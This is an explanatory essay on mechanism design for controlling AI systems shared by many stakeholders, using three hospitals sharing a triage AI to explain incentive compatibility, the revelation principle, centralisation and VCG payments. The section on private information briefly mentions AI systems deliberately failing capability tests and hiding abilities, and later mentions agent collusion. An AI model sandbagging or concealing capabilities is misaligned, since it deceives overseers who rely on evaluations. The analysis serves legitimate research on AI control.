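# Controlling AI systems when preferences, production information and data are held by many actors

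## The problem and the basic tools

Mechanism design is the branch of economic theory that studies collective decisions in which each participant has some of the relevant information and a stake in the result. Economists developed it to compare markets, auctions, regulators and voting rules in the same terms. In *The design of resource allocation mechanisms* (online edition 2011), Arrow and Hurwicz treat the economic system as the unknown to be solved for, whereas most economic analysis takes such institutions as given.

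The starting point was Friedrich Hayek's 1945 argument that economic institutions exist to communicate knowledge that no single person has. Leonid Hurwicz added that people who hold information may prefer to withhold or distort it, and in 1972 he introduced the idea of incentive compatibility to deal with this. According to the reference article *Incentive Compatibility* (1989), he called a process incentive-compatible if its participants would find no advantage in breaking its rules. In his Nobel lecture, *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory*, Myerson (2007) calls the introduction of this idea the pivotal moment for mechanism design.

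An AI system that serves many people raises the same problem. It has to act on things its controllers do not know, such as what each person wants or what a change would require of those who must carry it out. The controllers also do not fully know the system itself, because developers train it and then have to discover what it can do. Controlling such a system here means arranging how people with a stake determine what it does. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2024) proposed applying Hurwicz's idea to this task in *Incentive Compatibility for AI Alignment in Sociotechnical Systems*. Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026) have since worked out a formal theory for AI agents whose aims and abilities the designer does not know, in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*.

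### Three hospitals and one triage system

Suppose three hospitals, A, B and C, share one AI triage system. The system ranks emergency patients by urgency and can send patients from a full hospital to another. Running it well requires four kinds of private information, meaning information that one actor has and the others cannot observe.

The first is preferences. Each hospital privately knows how cautious it wants the system to be. A more cautious system catches more critically ill patients but also raises more false alarms, each of which takes a bed or a doctor from someone else. In *Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning*, Ashour and El-Banna (2026) project that AI-assisted triage could mean 12 to 38 fewer missed critical cases per 10,000 emergency visits, and 45 to 120 more false escalations. These projections rest on assumed thresholds and rates of illness,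 and nobody has observed them in a working department. Even if the figures were perfect, two hospitals facing the same trade-off could reasonably want different settings.

Production information covers costs, capacities and local conditions, such as what another staffed bed costs at B or how many diverted patients C can take on a winter night. Levin and colleagues (2026) have published an economic model of AI triage that users can adapt to local contexts, but someone still has to supply the local figures. The people who know those figures also have budgets to defend, so they may have a reason to misreport them.

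Actors may also hold different data. C's patient records may show that the system underestimates the risk of sepsis in elderly patients. If so, A and B would want to know, because it affects how cautious they should want the system to be.

Finally, the AI has a type of its own, which may include aims and abilities that nobody has measured. Bergemann and colleagues describe an AI agent by the actions it can take, its preferences over outcomes, and its beliefs and sources of information. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the type could be the parameters of the neural network, or some indicator of what it maximises. On one reading that Bergemann and colleagues offer, saying that a system "wants" something is only shorthand for saying that its choices form a coherent pattern, which is all the theory requires. The theory can therefore cover a triage system even if one reasonably doubts that the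 system wants anything.

It helps to distinguish preferences, costs, data and capabilities because they can be misrepresented and checked in different ways. No outside fact can settle whether A really wants a low setting, whereas a cost usually leaves traces in the accounts. C can withhold its records, but it would have to forge them to show something they do not contain. A capable system can fail a test on purpose, but an incapable one cannot pass it.

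### Why simply asking fails

The centre can sometimes get what it needs just by asking. Pratt and Zeckhauser describe a team whose members all share one objective. The centre tells each member what to report and what to do, and the members comply because they gain from the team's success. The only remaining problem is the expense and difficulty of passing messages. If the three hospitals cared only about the total health of the region, and agreed on how to measure it, their system would need little more than instructions and a way to pass messages.

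The three hospitals now have different interests. Caution is measured on a scale from 0 to 100, and the designer (whoever sets the rules that turn reports into decisions) sets it at the average of the hospitals' requests. Each hospital's ideal setting is 20, 40, 60 or 80. A hospital knows its own ideal and thinks these four values are equally likely for each of the others. The harm to a hospital grows with the square of the distance between the setting and its ideal.

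Say A's ideal is 20, B's is 40 and C's is 80. Honest requests would give a setting of about 47. But before B hears from the others, it expects their requests to add up to 100, because their ideals average 50. If B asks for 40, the expected setting is 140/3, or about 47. If it asks for 20, the expected setting is 120/3, exactly its ideal. So B asks for 20. By the same arithmetic, A would like to ask for less than zero and settles for 0, while C asks for 100. A hospital with an ideal of 60 would ask for 80. These four requests (0, 20, 80, 100) still average 50, so no hospital has reason to revise its own once it foresees that the others exaggerate too. The pattern is therefore an equilibrium, meaning that each actor does the best it can given what the others do. The system runs at 40, and none of the three requests matches the ideal of the hospital that made it.

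Payments alone do not stop people from misreporting their preferences. Myerson gives an example in which an object is worth $0 or $80 to the seller and $100 or $20 to the buyer, with even odds in each case. A mediator asks both for their values and, if a trade would benefit both, sets the price halfway between. A seller with a value of $0 who reports it truthfully gets $10 half the time and $50 the other half, for an average of $30. If he claims $80 instead, he loses the sale to the low-value buyer but gets $90 from the high-value buyer, for an average of $45. Two hospitals negotiating over a spare intensive-care bed would have the same incentive to lie.

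Real hospitals do respond to such incentives. In kidney exchange, patients whose willing donors are incompatible with them swap donors, and a central pool works best if hospitals enter all their pairs. *Mix and Match* (2010) shows in theory that a hospital may be able to match more of its own patients by keeping some of them out of the pool and matching them locally. In *Market Failure in Kidney Exchange*, Agarwal, Ashlagi and colleagues (2019) found this pattern in American data. Some 62% of exchange transplants involved patients and donors from the same hospital, and these often matched easy-to-match donors with easy-to-match patients. In a common pool, those donors could have made harder transplants possible. The national platforms rewarded a hospital according to the chance that its own patient would find a match, and gave it no credit for the additional transplants its pair made possible.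 Strategic withholding is only part of the problem, since hospitals also bear most of the cost of taking part. The paper estimates that the combined loss is hundreds of transplants a year.

Hospitals can also change the facts they report, without falsifying anything, by choosing a different treatment. In 2018 a new American rule for allocating donor hearts raised the priority of patients on a balloon pump, a device that supports a failing heart. Because the rule treated its use as a sign of urgency, doctors had a reason to choose the pump. Use of the pump to support patients until transplant then rose by more than 300%, according to the review *Bridging Over Troubled Waters*, though the pump's ease of use may explain part of the rise.

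Chremos and Malikopoulos (2022) conclude in *Mechanism Design Theory in Control Engineering* that a rational agent will not report truthfully "without a guaranteed compensation". This is true only if compensation can be something other than money. In their first example, two children divide a cake without any payment. One cuts and the other chooses. The cutter divides the cake evenly because he gets the piece that is left, and the parent doesn't need to know how either child values the pieces.

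### The basic terms

Designers state what they want from a set of rules in a small vocabulary.

| Term | Meaning | For the hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Type | Everything an actor privately knows that matters to the decision: its preferences, costs, abilities and evidence | B's ideal setting of 40, the cost of its next bed, and what its records show |
| Mechanism | Rules that fix what actors may report and what decision and payments follow | "Each hospital names a number from 0 to 100, and the system runs at the average" |
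| Incentive compatible | Each actor does best by reporting truthfully if the others do | Averaging fails: B gains by asking for 20 |
| Strategyproof | Truthful reporting is best whatever the others report | B would still report 40 after reading what A and C had sent in |
| Voluntary participation | No actor is worse off for taking part | Each hospital does at least as well as it would with its own triage nurses |
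| Budget balance | Payments among the participants sum to zero, with no outside subsidy and no money lost | Whatever A pays for a lower setting goes to B and C |

The meaning of "incentive compatibility" has shifted since 1972. Hurwicz used the term for the stricter condition in the table, strategyproofness (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, *Mechanism Design Theory*, 2007). He also proved that in a standard economy where people exchange goods, no strategyproof mechanism with voluntary participation can guarantee an efficient outcome, one where nobody can be made better off without making someone else worse off. Later economists therefore often used the weaker condition, which requires truth-telling to be best only on average, given what an actor believes about the others.

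### The revelation principle

The hospitals could choose the setting through several rounds of bargaining, a vote, an auction for influence over it, or any number of other procedures. Nobody could examine them all, but the revelation principle makes this unnecessary. By this theorem, for any equilibrium of any mechanism, there is a mechanism in which actors report their types truthfully and the outcome is the same.

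The proof starts with any mechanism and one of its equilibria. For example, in the equilibrium of the averaging rule, hospitals with ideals of 20, 40, 60 and 80 request 0, 20, 80 and 100 respectively.

The designer now announces a new mechanism in which each hospital states its ideal in confidence. The designer promises to look up what a hospital with that ideal would have requested in the old equilibrium, enter that request on its behalf, and apply the old averaging rule to the three requests.

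If B tells the truth, the designer enters 20, which is what B would have entered itself. If B claims an ideal of 60, the designer enters 80. B could have requested 80 under the old rule but chose not to, because that would have raised the expected setting to 60. Any other lie would likewise make the designer enter a request that B could have made before but had no reason to. So if the other hospitals are truthful, B does best to be truthful too. The same is true of A and C, and their honest reports produce a setting of 40, as the exaggerated ones did.

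The argument does not depend on averages or hospitals. Let *h* be the old rule and *s*ᵢ(*t*ᵢ) the message that actor *i* sends in equilibrium when its type is *t*ᵢ. The new rule is *h*\*(*t*₁, …, *t*ₙ) = *h*(*s*₁(*t*₁), …, *s*ₙ(*t*ₙ)). If an actor could gain by lying about its type under *h*\*, it could also have gained by changing its message under *h*, which is impossible in equilibrium. In Myerson's words, "nobody can gain by lying to himself". His version also covers hidden actions. The mediator recommends what each person should do, and obeying is best for the same reason that honesty is. Bergemann and colleagues extend the result to AI agents that can hide their capabilities.

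The philosopher Allan Gibbard gave the first version of the revelation principle in 1973. Several economists then independently arrived at a more general version, which Myerson extended furthest between 1979 and 1986.

The new mechanism produces the same outcomes as the old one, including the effects of the exaggeration, so it is no better. But the designer can now search for the best rule among truthful mechanisms alone, and truthfulness can be written as a list of inequalities. In Myerson's sale, for example, the mediator can stop the $0 seller from posing as an $80 seller by making that pose less profitable. When exactly one side claims to be reluctant, the trade goes ahead with probability 5/6, at a price that leaves the reluctant side no profit. The $0 seller then earns $33.33 on average whether he lies or not. As a result, one time in twelve, the two sides miss a trade that would have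 benefited both. No truthful rule that treats the two sides alike makes trade more likely, and by the revelation principle, neither does any symmetrical form of haggling.

The proof relies on strong assumptions. One is that the designer keeps its promises. B reveals its ideal only because it trusts the designer to enter 20 and not to use the knowledge for anything else. Another is that reports stay confidential, which is necessary because the mechanism is incentive compatible but not strategyproof. If B learned that A and C had both reported 20, it would know that the designer was about to enter two zeros. An honest report would then give a setting of about 7, while a claim of 80 would give 33, much closer to what B wants.

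The principle also ignores the effort of communicating. A single ideal setting is easy to report, but a type often contains far more information. Segal's *Communication in Economic Mechanisms* gives the example of auctions for bundles of items. If the hospitals shared 20 distinct resources and each had to value every combination, each report would contain more than a million numbers.

Finally, the designer has to know which types are possible. The look-up in the proof needs an entry for each ideal, and those entries came from an equilibrium that depended on the probability of each ideal. A designer might be able to draw up a plausible list for hospitals, but the right entry may be missing for an AI system with abilities nobody has thought to test.

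Even when all of this holds, truth-telling may not be the only equilibrium. Suppose the three hospitals choose between two settings by majority vote. An honest vote can never hurt the hospital that casts it. But if each hospital expects the other two to vote for the setting that all three dislike, its own vote changes nothing, so all three may vote for that setting. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences cites a starker case, the double auction, in which a buyer and a seller each name a price and trade if the bid exceeds the asking price. It has infinitely many equilibria, ranging from the best result that incentives allow to no gains at all. In 1977, Eric Maskin showed when a designer can make every equilibrium a good one, and the conditions are demanding. For AI agents, Bergemann and colleagues guarantee only that the desired behaviour is *an* equilibrium. They leave the stronger guarantee,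 which might deter agents from colluding, to future work.

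## Deciding what to centralise

The revelation principle implies that a designer could in theory collect a truthful report from every actor and make every decision at the centre. In practice, a full report may be too long to send, and people cannot always report what they know. A designer therefore has to choose which decisions one AI system should make for everyone and which should stay with the people who hold the knowledge. The three hospitals might let their system decide only where ambulances go, or also let it set staffing and bed numbers. Economists argued about the same choice for whole economies in the socialist calculation debate.

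### Mises, Lange and Hayek

In 1920 the Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises argued that socialist planners could not tell which of two ways of making something uses up fewer valuable resources. If the state owns every factory and machine, nobody buys or sells them, so they have no market prices for planners to compare.

Oskar Lange, a Polish economist, replied in 1936 that prices do not have to come from a market. A planning board could announce a price for each machine or material and let factory managers respond to it. The board would raise the price of any good that ran short and lower the price of any that piled up. By trial and error, it would arrive at the prices a competitive market would have reached.

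Hayek argued in 1945 that the data for a central economic plan never exist in one place, because much of the relevant knowledge is about local and temporary circumstances. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, recall his examples of knowing that a truck would otherwise travel half empty, or that surplus stock could cover an interruption in supply. Prices let people act on such knowledge without passing it on. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and users of tin economise without knowing why. Hayek concluded that the people familiar with the circumstances should make the decisions.

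Lange's last reply appeared in 1967, after his death. According to *Max* (Parson, 2020), he merely stated that computers had made the problem feasible, even easy.

The socialist calculation debate mixed together three obstacles to central planning: computing a good allocation from known data, getting local knowledge to the centre, and getting people to report it honestly. The computers Lange proposed using directly help only with the first.

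### What more capable AI changes

Computation is the obstacle that has shrunk the most. In *Crisis without Collapse*, Ova (2026) considers a plan with ten billion variables and a computer that performs 10¹⁸ operations a second. If the problem is linear, meaning that doubling every input doubles every output, the classical bound on the time needed to solve it is about three billion years. A bound from 2019 is about six days, and better algorithms would shorten the time further.

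Real economies, however, are not linear. Half a hospital is of little use, and many industries have large fixed costs. These features make planning an integer programming problem, and no known algorithm solves every such problem quickly. *A Formalization of Austrian Economics. Praxeological Foundations* (2026) proves that no algorithm can decide, for every economy its formal language can describe, whether some allocation achieves a given policy goal. But a planner has to deal with only one economy, and for three hospitals computation is hardly an objection. Markets do not compute the optimum either, as Ova points out, so a planner needs only a better approximation than the market's.

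AI also makes more local knowledge transferable. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig describe systems that digitise old records, learn skills from experts' transcripts and eye-tracking data, and find patterns that no person could. Walmart's headquarters can now learn from sales data what only a shopkeeper once knew. But some knowledge leaves little data. Rare cases supply few examples, and people create some knowledge only by trying things. A nurse may notice that a patient looks wrong before any instrument registers it, and the centre can't learn from what she noticed unless she records it.

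The incentive to misreport is the hardest of the three to remove. Fernández-Villaverde (2020), in *Simple Rules for a Complex World with Artificial Intelligence*, illustrates it with the teaching timetable of his economics department. About 32 people submit requests, and someone with a spreadsheet can find the best timetable in a couple of hours, but the requests can misstate people's preferences. He might not much mind teaching a large class on a new topic, which would benefit the students, but nobody would pay him for the extra work, so he asks for a small class on an old topic.

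The department could try something like Lange's prices and ask each teacher to state the pay at which he would teach each course. A teacher who believed that his colleagues disliked the large course would then overstate his own price to raise the pay. Even a perfect timetable would not determine how well he prepares his lectures, which the department cannot observe, and more computing power would not solve either problem.

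Ova adds a difficulty specific to AI planners. A model learns what people value largely from the choices they made when they had to pay. If the planner replaced the market, it would lose its source of new data on those choices. Ova presents this as an argument, not a theorem, and says that a way of getting people to reveal their preferences without binding budgets would refute it.

Both authors take the incentive problem as a reason to keep markets, but it weakens markets too. Myerson's buyer and seller, for instance, miss some worthwhile trades when they haggle. Fernández-Villaverde concedes that an incentive-compatible timetable may exist, though he expects it to be too complex to use on larger problems. AI can also observe some things that people would otherwise have to report. If the triage system can see from the bed sensors that C has four empty beds, C cannot claim to be full, though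 it can still claim that it has no staff for them.

### Headquarters and two managers

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig give the most precise account of when centralising is worthwhile. Their model has a headquarters and two local managers, such as the central office of a café chain and the people who run two of its cafés. Each café's premises and ovens are an asset that either its manager or headquarters can own. The parties first decide who owns each asset. Each then puts in effort that no contract can fully specify, and finally they divide what they have produced.

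They divide it by the Shapley value, which gives each party its average contribution over all six orders in which the three could join. The managers cannot team up without headquarters, so a manager who joins before headquarters contributes only what she can produce alone. This happens in three of the orders. In one order she joins headquarters before the other manager does, and in two she joins after both. Her reward for extra effort is therefore one half of what the effort adds when she is alone, one sixth of what it adds when she is with headquarters only, and one third of what it adds in the full group.

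What to centralise then depends on two numbers. The coordination multiplier λ is the factor by which effort becomes more productive when headquarters directs both assets together. Local autonomy α is the fraction of the productivity a manager has with headquarters that she can achieve alone with her own asset.

Suppose an extra hour of a manager's work adds $60 when she works with headquarters and only her own café is involved, and suppose α is 0.2. If she owns the café, she gets a sixth of $60, which is $10, plus half of the $12 that she could add alone, which is $6. Her reward is $16. If headquarters owns both cafés, she can produce nothing alone, but her hour with headquarters now adds $60 × λ, and her sixth of that is $10 × λ. This exceeds $16 when λ is above 1.6. (The full group has all the assets either way, so its part of her reward is the same under both arrangements.) In general,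 centralising gives managers more reason to work if λ/6 is greater than 1/6 + α/2, that is, if

λ > 1 + 3α.

Headquarters always has more reason to invest when it owns the assets. If λ passes the threshold, all three parties therefore invest more under central ownership, and the total surplus is higher. Central ownership may also produce a higher surplus when λ is below the threshold, if the gain from headquarters' own investment is large enough.

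The result reverses if the managers' knowledge is inalienable (they cannot hand it over). Each café is useless without its manager's knowledge of the neighbourhood. If headquarters owns both cafés but only one manager works with it, the second café adds nothing, so there is no coordination gain to share. The manager's reward falls to $10, compared with $16 if she owns her café. Headquarters' incentives are the same either way, so local ownership is better however large λ is. When AI makes the knowledge transferable, headquarters can acquire it along with the café, and the condition λ > 1 + 3α applies again.

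Headquarters may also be unable to process everything it receives. With *N* managers and a headquarters that can handle *K* of their assets, the condition becomes

λ > (*N*/*K*) × (1 + α(*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1)).

For three hospitals and α = 0.2, the threshold is 1.4 if the centre can handle all three (*K* = 3) and 4.2 if it can handle only one (*K* = 1). AI that raises *K* therefore strengthens the case for centralising, even if it uncovers no new knowledge.

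Brynjolfsson and Hitzig first cite evidence from retail. In the 1980s the bakery chain Mrs. Fields Cookies installed a system that told each shop when to mix dough, bake and hand out free samples. "We have removed the decision-making process from the store level," its co-founder said. Walmart linked its stores to headquarters by satellite from 1987 and moved stock decisions to the centre. Over a longer period, the four largest American retailers' share of sales rose from under 15% in the 1970s to over 40%. Other studies they cite find that firms that invest more in information technology grow larger.

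The two companies illustrate the model well. The market shares are weaker evidence, because a large firm can still leave many decisions to its branches, and retailers may have grown for other reasons. Nearly all of the evidence also predates modern AI. A direct test would check whether firms that adopt AI take decisions away from local managers, which Brynjolfsson and Hitzig list as future work.

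The model also assumes that knowledge is either transferable or not, and that whoever transfers it does so accurately. It therefore covers computation and local knowledge but not the incentive to misreport.

Despite that gap, the model is useful for sorting the hospitals' decisions. Diverting ambulances is a good candidate for centralising, because a hospital acting alone cannot balance the load across all three and the bed counts are already in a database. Opening another bed on a winter night depends on who would take an extra shift and whether the ward could cope, so that decision probably belongs to the hospital. How cautious the system should be is a different kind of question, because the hospitals disagree about it even when they know the same facts.

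### Objections to centralising

The economist Avi Goldfarb replied in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization* that knowledge can also move outwards. He observes that a franchise's headquarters holds much of the hard-to-copy knowledge, such as marketing and supply chains, while local work often follows a manual. AI could give a restaurant owner the forecasting and stock control that once required a large company. He cites an experiment in which individuals with AI matched teams without it on an innovation task. He also expects access to spread widely, since 40% of American adults under 65 had used generative AI by late 2024.

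Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that headquarters' knowledge may become transferable too, but they argue that coordination still favours the centre when local decisions depend heavily on one another. The disagreement is largely about λ. An AI adviser could make each hospital better at reading its own scans without central control, because one hospital's reading does not affect another's. But three hospitals with excellent advisers could still send their overflow to the same hospital. Goldfarb's answer to such problems is a platform, such as Shopify, that provides shared tools while sellers continue to make their own decisions.

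Daron Acemoglu, also an economist, raised a different objection in a 2023 essay for Project Syndicate. He argues that even if an AI could do all the data collection and computation that markets do, it would concentrate power in the hands of whoever controlled it. He gives the example of the famine that killed five million Ukrainians in the early 1930s. Stalin had enough information and used it to extract as much grain as he could, so the famine was not the result of a miscalculation. Acemoglu also doubts that markets will keep information dispersed by themselves, since a large share of humanity may come to rely on the same model. He therefore favours regulation to protect decentralisation, whereas others have long used Hayek's argument to oppose regulation.

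This objection does not depend on any of the three obstacles, so technical progress cannot resolve it. A designer who has good reason to centralise ambulance diversion still has to ask who can change the diversion rules.

### Quantities, prices or taxes

A central decision-maker does not have to issue orders. Parson imagines an AI called Max, which has unlimited computing power, and compares three ways it could run an economy.

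Max could tell each firm what quantities it will receive and must deliver. The planned quantities might balance perfectly, but managers would still have private information and some freedom of action. They could cut quality, skim off supplies or mistreat workers wherever Max could not see. Parson concludes that no amount of computing power would solve this problem.

If Max set prices instead, as Lange proposed, managers could organise production as they liked and keep some of the profit, which would give them a reason to cut waste and improve the product. But Max would need the same data that markets generate about resources, technology and tastes. Parson calls data the "weakest and most troublesome link" in the scheme.

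He therefore prefers to let buyers and sellers agree their own prices and have Max add a tax or subsidy to each transaction. Such taxes, which economists call Pigovian taxes, make people pay for harm that their dealings do to others, such as pollution. Max would get most of its information from the market and correct the market only where it fails.

Under these designs, the system could order B to take six of C's patients, set a fee for every transferred patient, or let the hospitals agree on fees and add a charge when a transfer takes up a bed that A is likely to need. The added charge is a corrective tax. It requires the least knowledge of the three, which reduces the reporting problem but doesn't remove it. The system still has to know how likely A is to need the bed, and if it has to ask A, A has a reason to exaggerate.

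A recent simulation seems to favour planning much more strongly. Fernández Salguero (2026), in *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning*, generated artificial economies with 150 sectors and 140 firms. A planner, a market and a "meta-market" with stronger hedging and price smoothing each ran the same economies. A scoring function combined eleven kinds of loss, including unmet needs, inequality, corruption and violations of rights.

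| | Average loss, 10 training economies | Average loss, 5 further economies |
|---|---|---|
| Planner | 0.102 | 0.110 |
| Market | 0.307 | 0.313 |
| Meta-market | 0.268 | 0.270 |

The planner also won in each of 100 other economies, and a search found no conditions under which it lost. But the author explains why these results are weak evidence about real planning. The program assigned firms to sectors at random, so in a typical economy 61 of the 150 sectors had no firm, and no new firm could enter. It also set the planner's rights violations to zero. The planner knew how much each sector needed from every other, while the firms did not use this information. The planner also received a summary of the local knowledge that Hayek thought could not reach the centre.

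These choices leave out much of the problem of local knowledge. The simulation does little more to address honesty. A separate test fined people enough to make exaggeration unprofitable, but the fines relied on an audit signal that was already close to the truth. The simulation also didn't include several planners with overlapping authority, despite the "polycentric" in its title. So far, it is useful as a framework in which others could run a fairer comparison.

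### How much people have to communicate

Hayek claimed that prices reduce how much people need to communicate, and later economists proved a version of this. Suppose someone proposes an allocation and announces one price for each good. Each person checks whether they would prefer anything else they could afford at those prices. If nobody would, the allocation is efficient. In the 1970s, Hurwicz, and separately Kenneth Mount and Stanley Reiter, showed that no other method in a broad class described by Segal can check efficiency using fewer numbers. The proof applies to economies with divisible goods, diminishing returns and no side effects on third parties.

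One price per good is not enough when goods are indivisible and people want them in combination. Suppose A values a spare bed and a specialist nurse at $3,000 as a pair, but at nothing separately. B values either one at $2,000 and has no use for the other. The best outcome is for A to get both. But B will buy one unless each costs at least $2,000, and at those prices the pair costs at least $4,000, so A will not buy it. The designer needs a separate price for the pair, such as $2,500 for both when either item alone also costs $2,500.

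With *n* items there are 2ⁿ − 1 possible bundles, which is 7 for three items and more than a billion for thirty. Nisan and Segal (2006) proved in *The communication requirements of efficient allocations and supporting prices* that any procedure that always finds the best allocation must also reveal prices that support it. For some preferences, those prices must include a separate figure for every bundle, which is as much information as one participant's complete preferences. Even guaranteeing a better result than selling everything as a single lot requires communication that grows exponentially with the number of items.

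This limit concerns only communication, so it holds even if everyone is honest and the centre has a faster computer. It depends on the centre knowing nothing in advance about what people want. If the items are substitutes, so that a higher price for one never reduces demand for another, a price for each item is enough. If the items are identical, a very short exchange gets close to the best result. The hospitals could therefore allocate ordinary beds with little communication, but specialised teams and equipment that work only in combination could require far more.

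### AI proxies that ask the questions

Language models might ease this burden because they can already predict much of what people tend to want. *Accelerated Preference Elicitation with LLM-Based Proxies* (Huang, Lock and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea in combinatorial auctions, where participants bid for bundles of items. Each bidder has a proxy, a program that questions the bidder and bids on the bidder's behalf. The auctioneer collects the proxies' bids, computes an allocation and prices, and asks whether each bidder is satisfied. Proxies for dissatisfied bidders then update their bids, and this repeats until everyone is satisfied.

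The baseline is the standard proxy, which starts with no information about the bidder's preferences. It asks which bundle the bidder would prefer at the current prices, then removes items one by one and asks whether the value has changed. The new proxies use a language model to choose the questions. The more advanced ones also estimate the value of bundles they have not asked about, and reduce each estimate by a quarter to avoid bidding too much. One design begins with an open-ended question in ordinary language. In the paper's example, Carlos goes to a farmers' market with $7 and likes only red fruit. From this, a proxy can guess that he does not want a banana.

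The best of Huang and colleagues' proxies came close to the highest possible total value for bidders, with up to five times fewer questions than the baseline. *LLM-Powered Preference Elicitation in Combinatorial Assignment* (2025) reports better allocations and less mental effort for participants in problems such as assigning students to courses.

However, the bidders in the auction experiment were other language models, not people, and each worked from a short written description. Different models gave similar values from the same description, which Huang and colleagues take as a sign that the simulation is reliable. The agreement may also mean that simulated bidders are unusually easy for a language model to predict, since a real hospital manager has preferences that do not follow from a paragraph about her.

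A proxy that estimates the value of every bundle spares the bidder most of the questions, but with thirty items it would have to make more than a billion estimates. It would therefore need a way to decide which bundles to ignore.

The experiment also assumed that bidders answer truthfully, so whether proxies bid truthfully needs to be tested separately. If a hospital gains by exaggerating its needs to the auctioneer, it gains just as much by exaggerating them to its proxy.

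## Eliciting preferences with payments

A hospital that exaggerates its needs pays nothing for the influence it gains. The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism instead charges each participant for the loss its presence causes the others. William Vickrey worked out the idea for auctions in 1961, and Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves generalised it in the early 1970s.

### The VCG mechanism

Suppose the three hospitals must choose between a cautious and a fast setting for their triage system. The cautious setting is worth $60,000 a year to A. The fast setting is worth $40,000 a year to B and $30,000 a year to C. Each hospital places no value on the other setting. The hospitals report their values, and the designer chooses the setting with the higher total. This is the fast setting, with $70,000 against $60,000.

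The designer works out what B owes by repeating the comparison without B. Cautious would then win by 60 to 30, and A and C together would get 60. With B present, they get only C's 30. B's presence reduces their total by 30, so B pays 30.

| Hospital | Best total for the others without it | Total for the others under fast | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 70 | 0 |
| B | 60 | 30 | 30 |
| C | 60 | 40 | 20 |

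A could make the cautious setting win by claiming 80. But B and C would then lose 70, so A would have to pay 70 for a setting worth 60 to it. B cannot reduce its payment by claiming less than 40, because the 30 it pays depends only on what A and C report. If B claimed less than 30, it would lose the fast setting.

The general argument is short. Let *V*₋ᵢ(*x*) be the total value that everyone except actor *i* reports for option *x*, and let *x*\* be the option the designer chooses. Actor *i* pays max *V*₋ᵢ(*x*) − *V*₋ᵢ(*x*\*), which leaves it with

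*v*ᵢ(*x*\*) + *V*₋ᵢ(*x*\*) − max *V*₋ᵢ(*x*).

Actor *i*'s report cannot change the last term, so *i* wants the designer to choose the option with the highest sum of *i*'s true value and the others' reported values. The designer does this if *i* reports truthfully. This holds even if the others lie, so VCG is strategyproof.

Truthful actors also never end up with a negative net payoff, as long as no option has a negative value for them. They may still prefer not to take part, however. A pays nothing but gets a setting it did not want, so it will stay out if it can and already runs a cautious system of its own.

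### Where VCG fails

The designer collects a total of 50 from B and C and cannot return it to the hospitals, because a refund can give a hospital a reason to lie. Suppose the designer splits the money equally among the three. A, which pays nothing, would get about 16.7. If A claims 69 instead of 60, fast still wins, but B's payment rises to 39 and C's to 29, so A's share rises to about 22.7.

Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont proved in the 1970s that, for collective decisions of this kind, no strategyproof mechanism can always choose the option with the highest total value and balance its budget. Changing how payments are refunded therefore cannot solve the problem in general.

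The three hospitals are enough to show why. Under any efficient and strategyproof rule, each hospital pays a fee that its own report cannot change, minus the total that the others report for the winning setting. Each hospital's value for the winning setting is subtracted twice, once in each of the other two hospitals' payments. For the payments to sum to zero, the three fees must therefore add up to twice the winning total. This must hold whatever the hospitals report, including the eight cases in which each reports either its value above or 0. Now add up the winning totals in these eight cases, with a minus sign whenever an odd number of hospitals report 0:

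70 − (70 + 60 + 60) + (60 + 40 + 30) − 0 = 10.

The same calculation for the fees gives a total of 0, but the total would have to be 20. A's fee is the same whether A reports 60 or 0, and these two cases have opposite signs, so A's fees cancel. B's and C's fees cancel in the same way.

The money must go to someone whose reports play no part in the decision. If a company sells the system to the hospitals, it can keep the 50. A group of public hospitals trying to govern a system they own would lose the 50.

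B and C can also cheat together. If both claim 100, fast wins by 200 to 60, and it would still win by 100 to 60 if either of them were absent. Neither changes the decision, so neither pays. They don't need a binding agreement, since neither could gain by backing out. The fast setting was the better choice in this example, but if it were worth only 10 to each of them, it would still win with the same claims, at a net loss of 40 to the group. One hospital could do this alone by registering under two names, which is a particular risk when the participants are software agents.

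Another problem is that VCG measures how much a hospital cares by how much it would pay. If A's budget doubled, it might offer 120 instead of 60, and cautious would win even though nothing about the patients had changed. This may be tolerable when the hospitals are dividing up spare beds. It is much harder to defend when they are deciding a question of values, such as how many false alarms are worth one life saved, because richer participants then get more say over what is right.

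The derivation also assumes that each hospital knows what a setting is worth to it, and that learning what the others know would not change this valuation.

### Paying for influence over a shared model

The hospitals had two options, but a language model can produce an enormous number of replies, and a participant may care about all of them. Developers commonly adjust such a model by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains it on people's comparisons of its outputs. They usually use the comparisons to build a reward model, a program that scores each possible reply.

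In *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) consider a provider that trains one model for several groups, such as hospitals in the same city with different specialities. Each group reports a reward model and its number of members. The provider then looks for the model that maximizes the groups' total expected score, weighted by group size, minus a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

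Without payments, a group can usually gain by lying about its preferences. If it gives every reply some positive score but likes some replies more than others, it can always gain by understating the score of the reply it likes least. Training then moves the model further towards the replies the group prefers.

VCG with one change removes this gain. The provider trains another model without group *i* and compares how well the two models serve everyone else. The change is that this comparison also includes the penalty for moving away from the original model, treated as the report of an extra participant who is always truthful. Sun and colleagues prove that each group then does best by reporting both its scores and its size truthfully, and that no truthful group pays more than the model is worth to it. For the most common penalties, they also prove that any other payment that makes truthful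 reporting optimal differs from this one only by an amount that the group's own report cannot affect. If errors distort the scores by at most ε, a group with *w* members can gain at most 2*w*ε by lying about its scores.

The main practical obstacle is the amount of computation needed to calculate the payments. With three hospitals, the provider would need four training runs, one for the model they use and three to work out what each hospital owes. Sun and colleagues suggest two shortcuts. The provider could use the intermediate versions saved during the main run, but truthfulness is no longer guaranteed. It could also stop the extra runs early, which preserves truthfulness in theory but may leave the provider owing money to some groups.

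They tried the mechanism on Llama 2, a small open model, with two pairs of simulated groups. One pair was split between harmless and humorous answers, and the other between faithful and high-quality summaries. A group gained influence by inflating its size or exaggerating its differences from the other group, but its payment always rose by more than the gain was worth. The experiment demonstrates the mechanism more than it tests it. To save training costs, they chose from a short list of blended models, and because a computer can find the best model on such a list exactly, the theorem all but guarantees the result. No people took part, so the experiment doesn't show whether real groups would understand the rule well enough to be honest.

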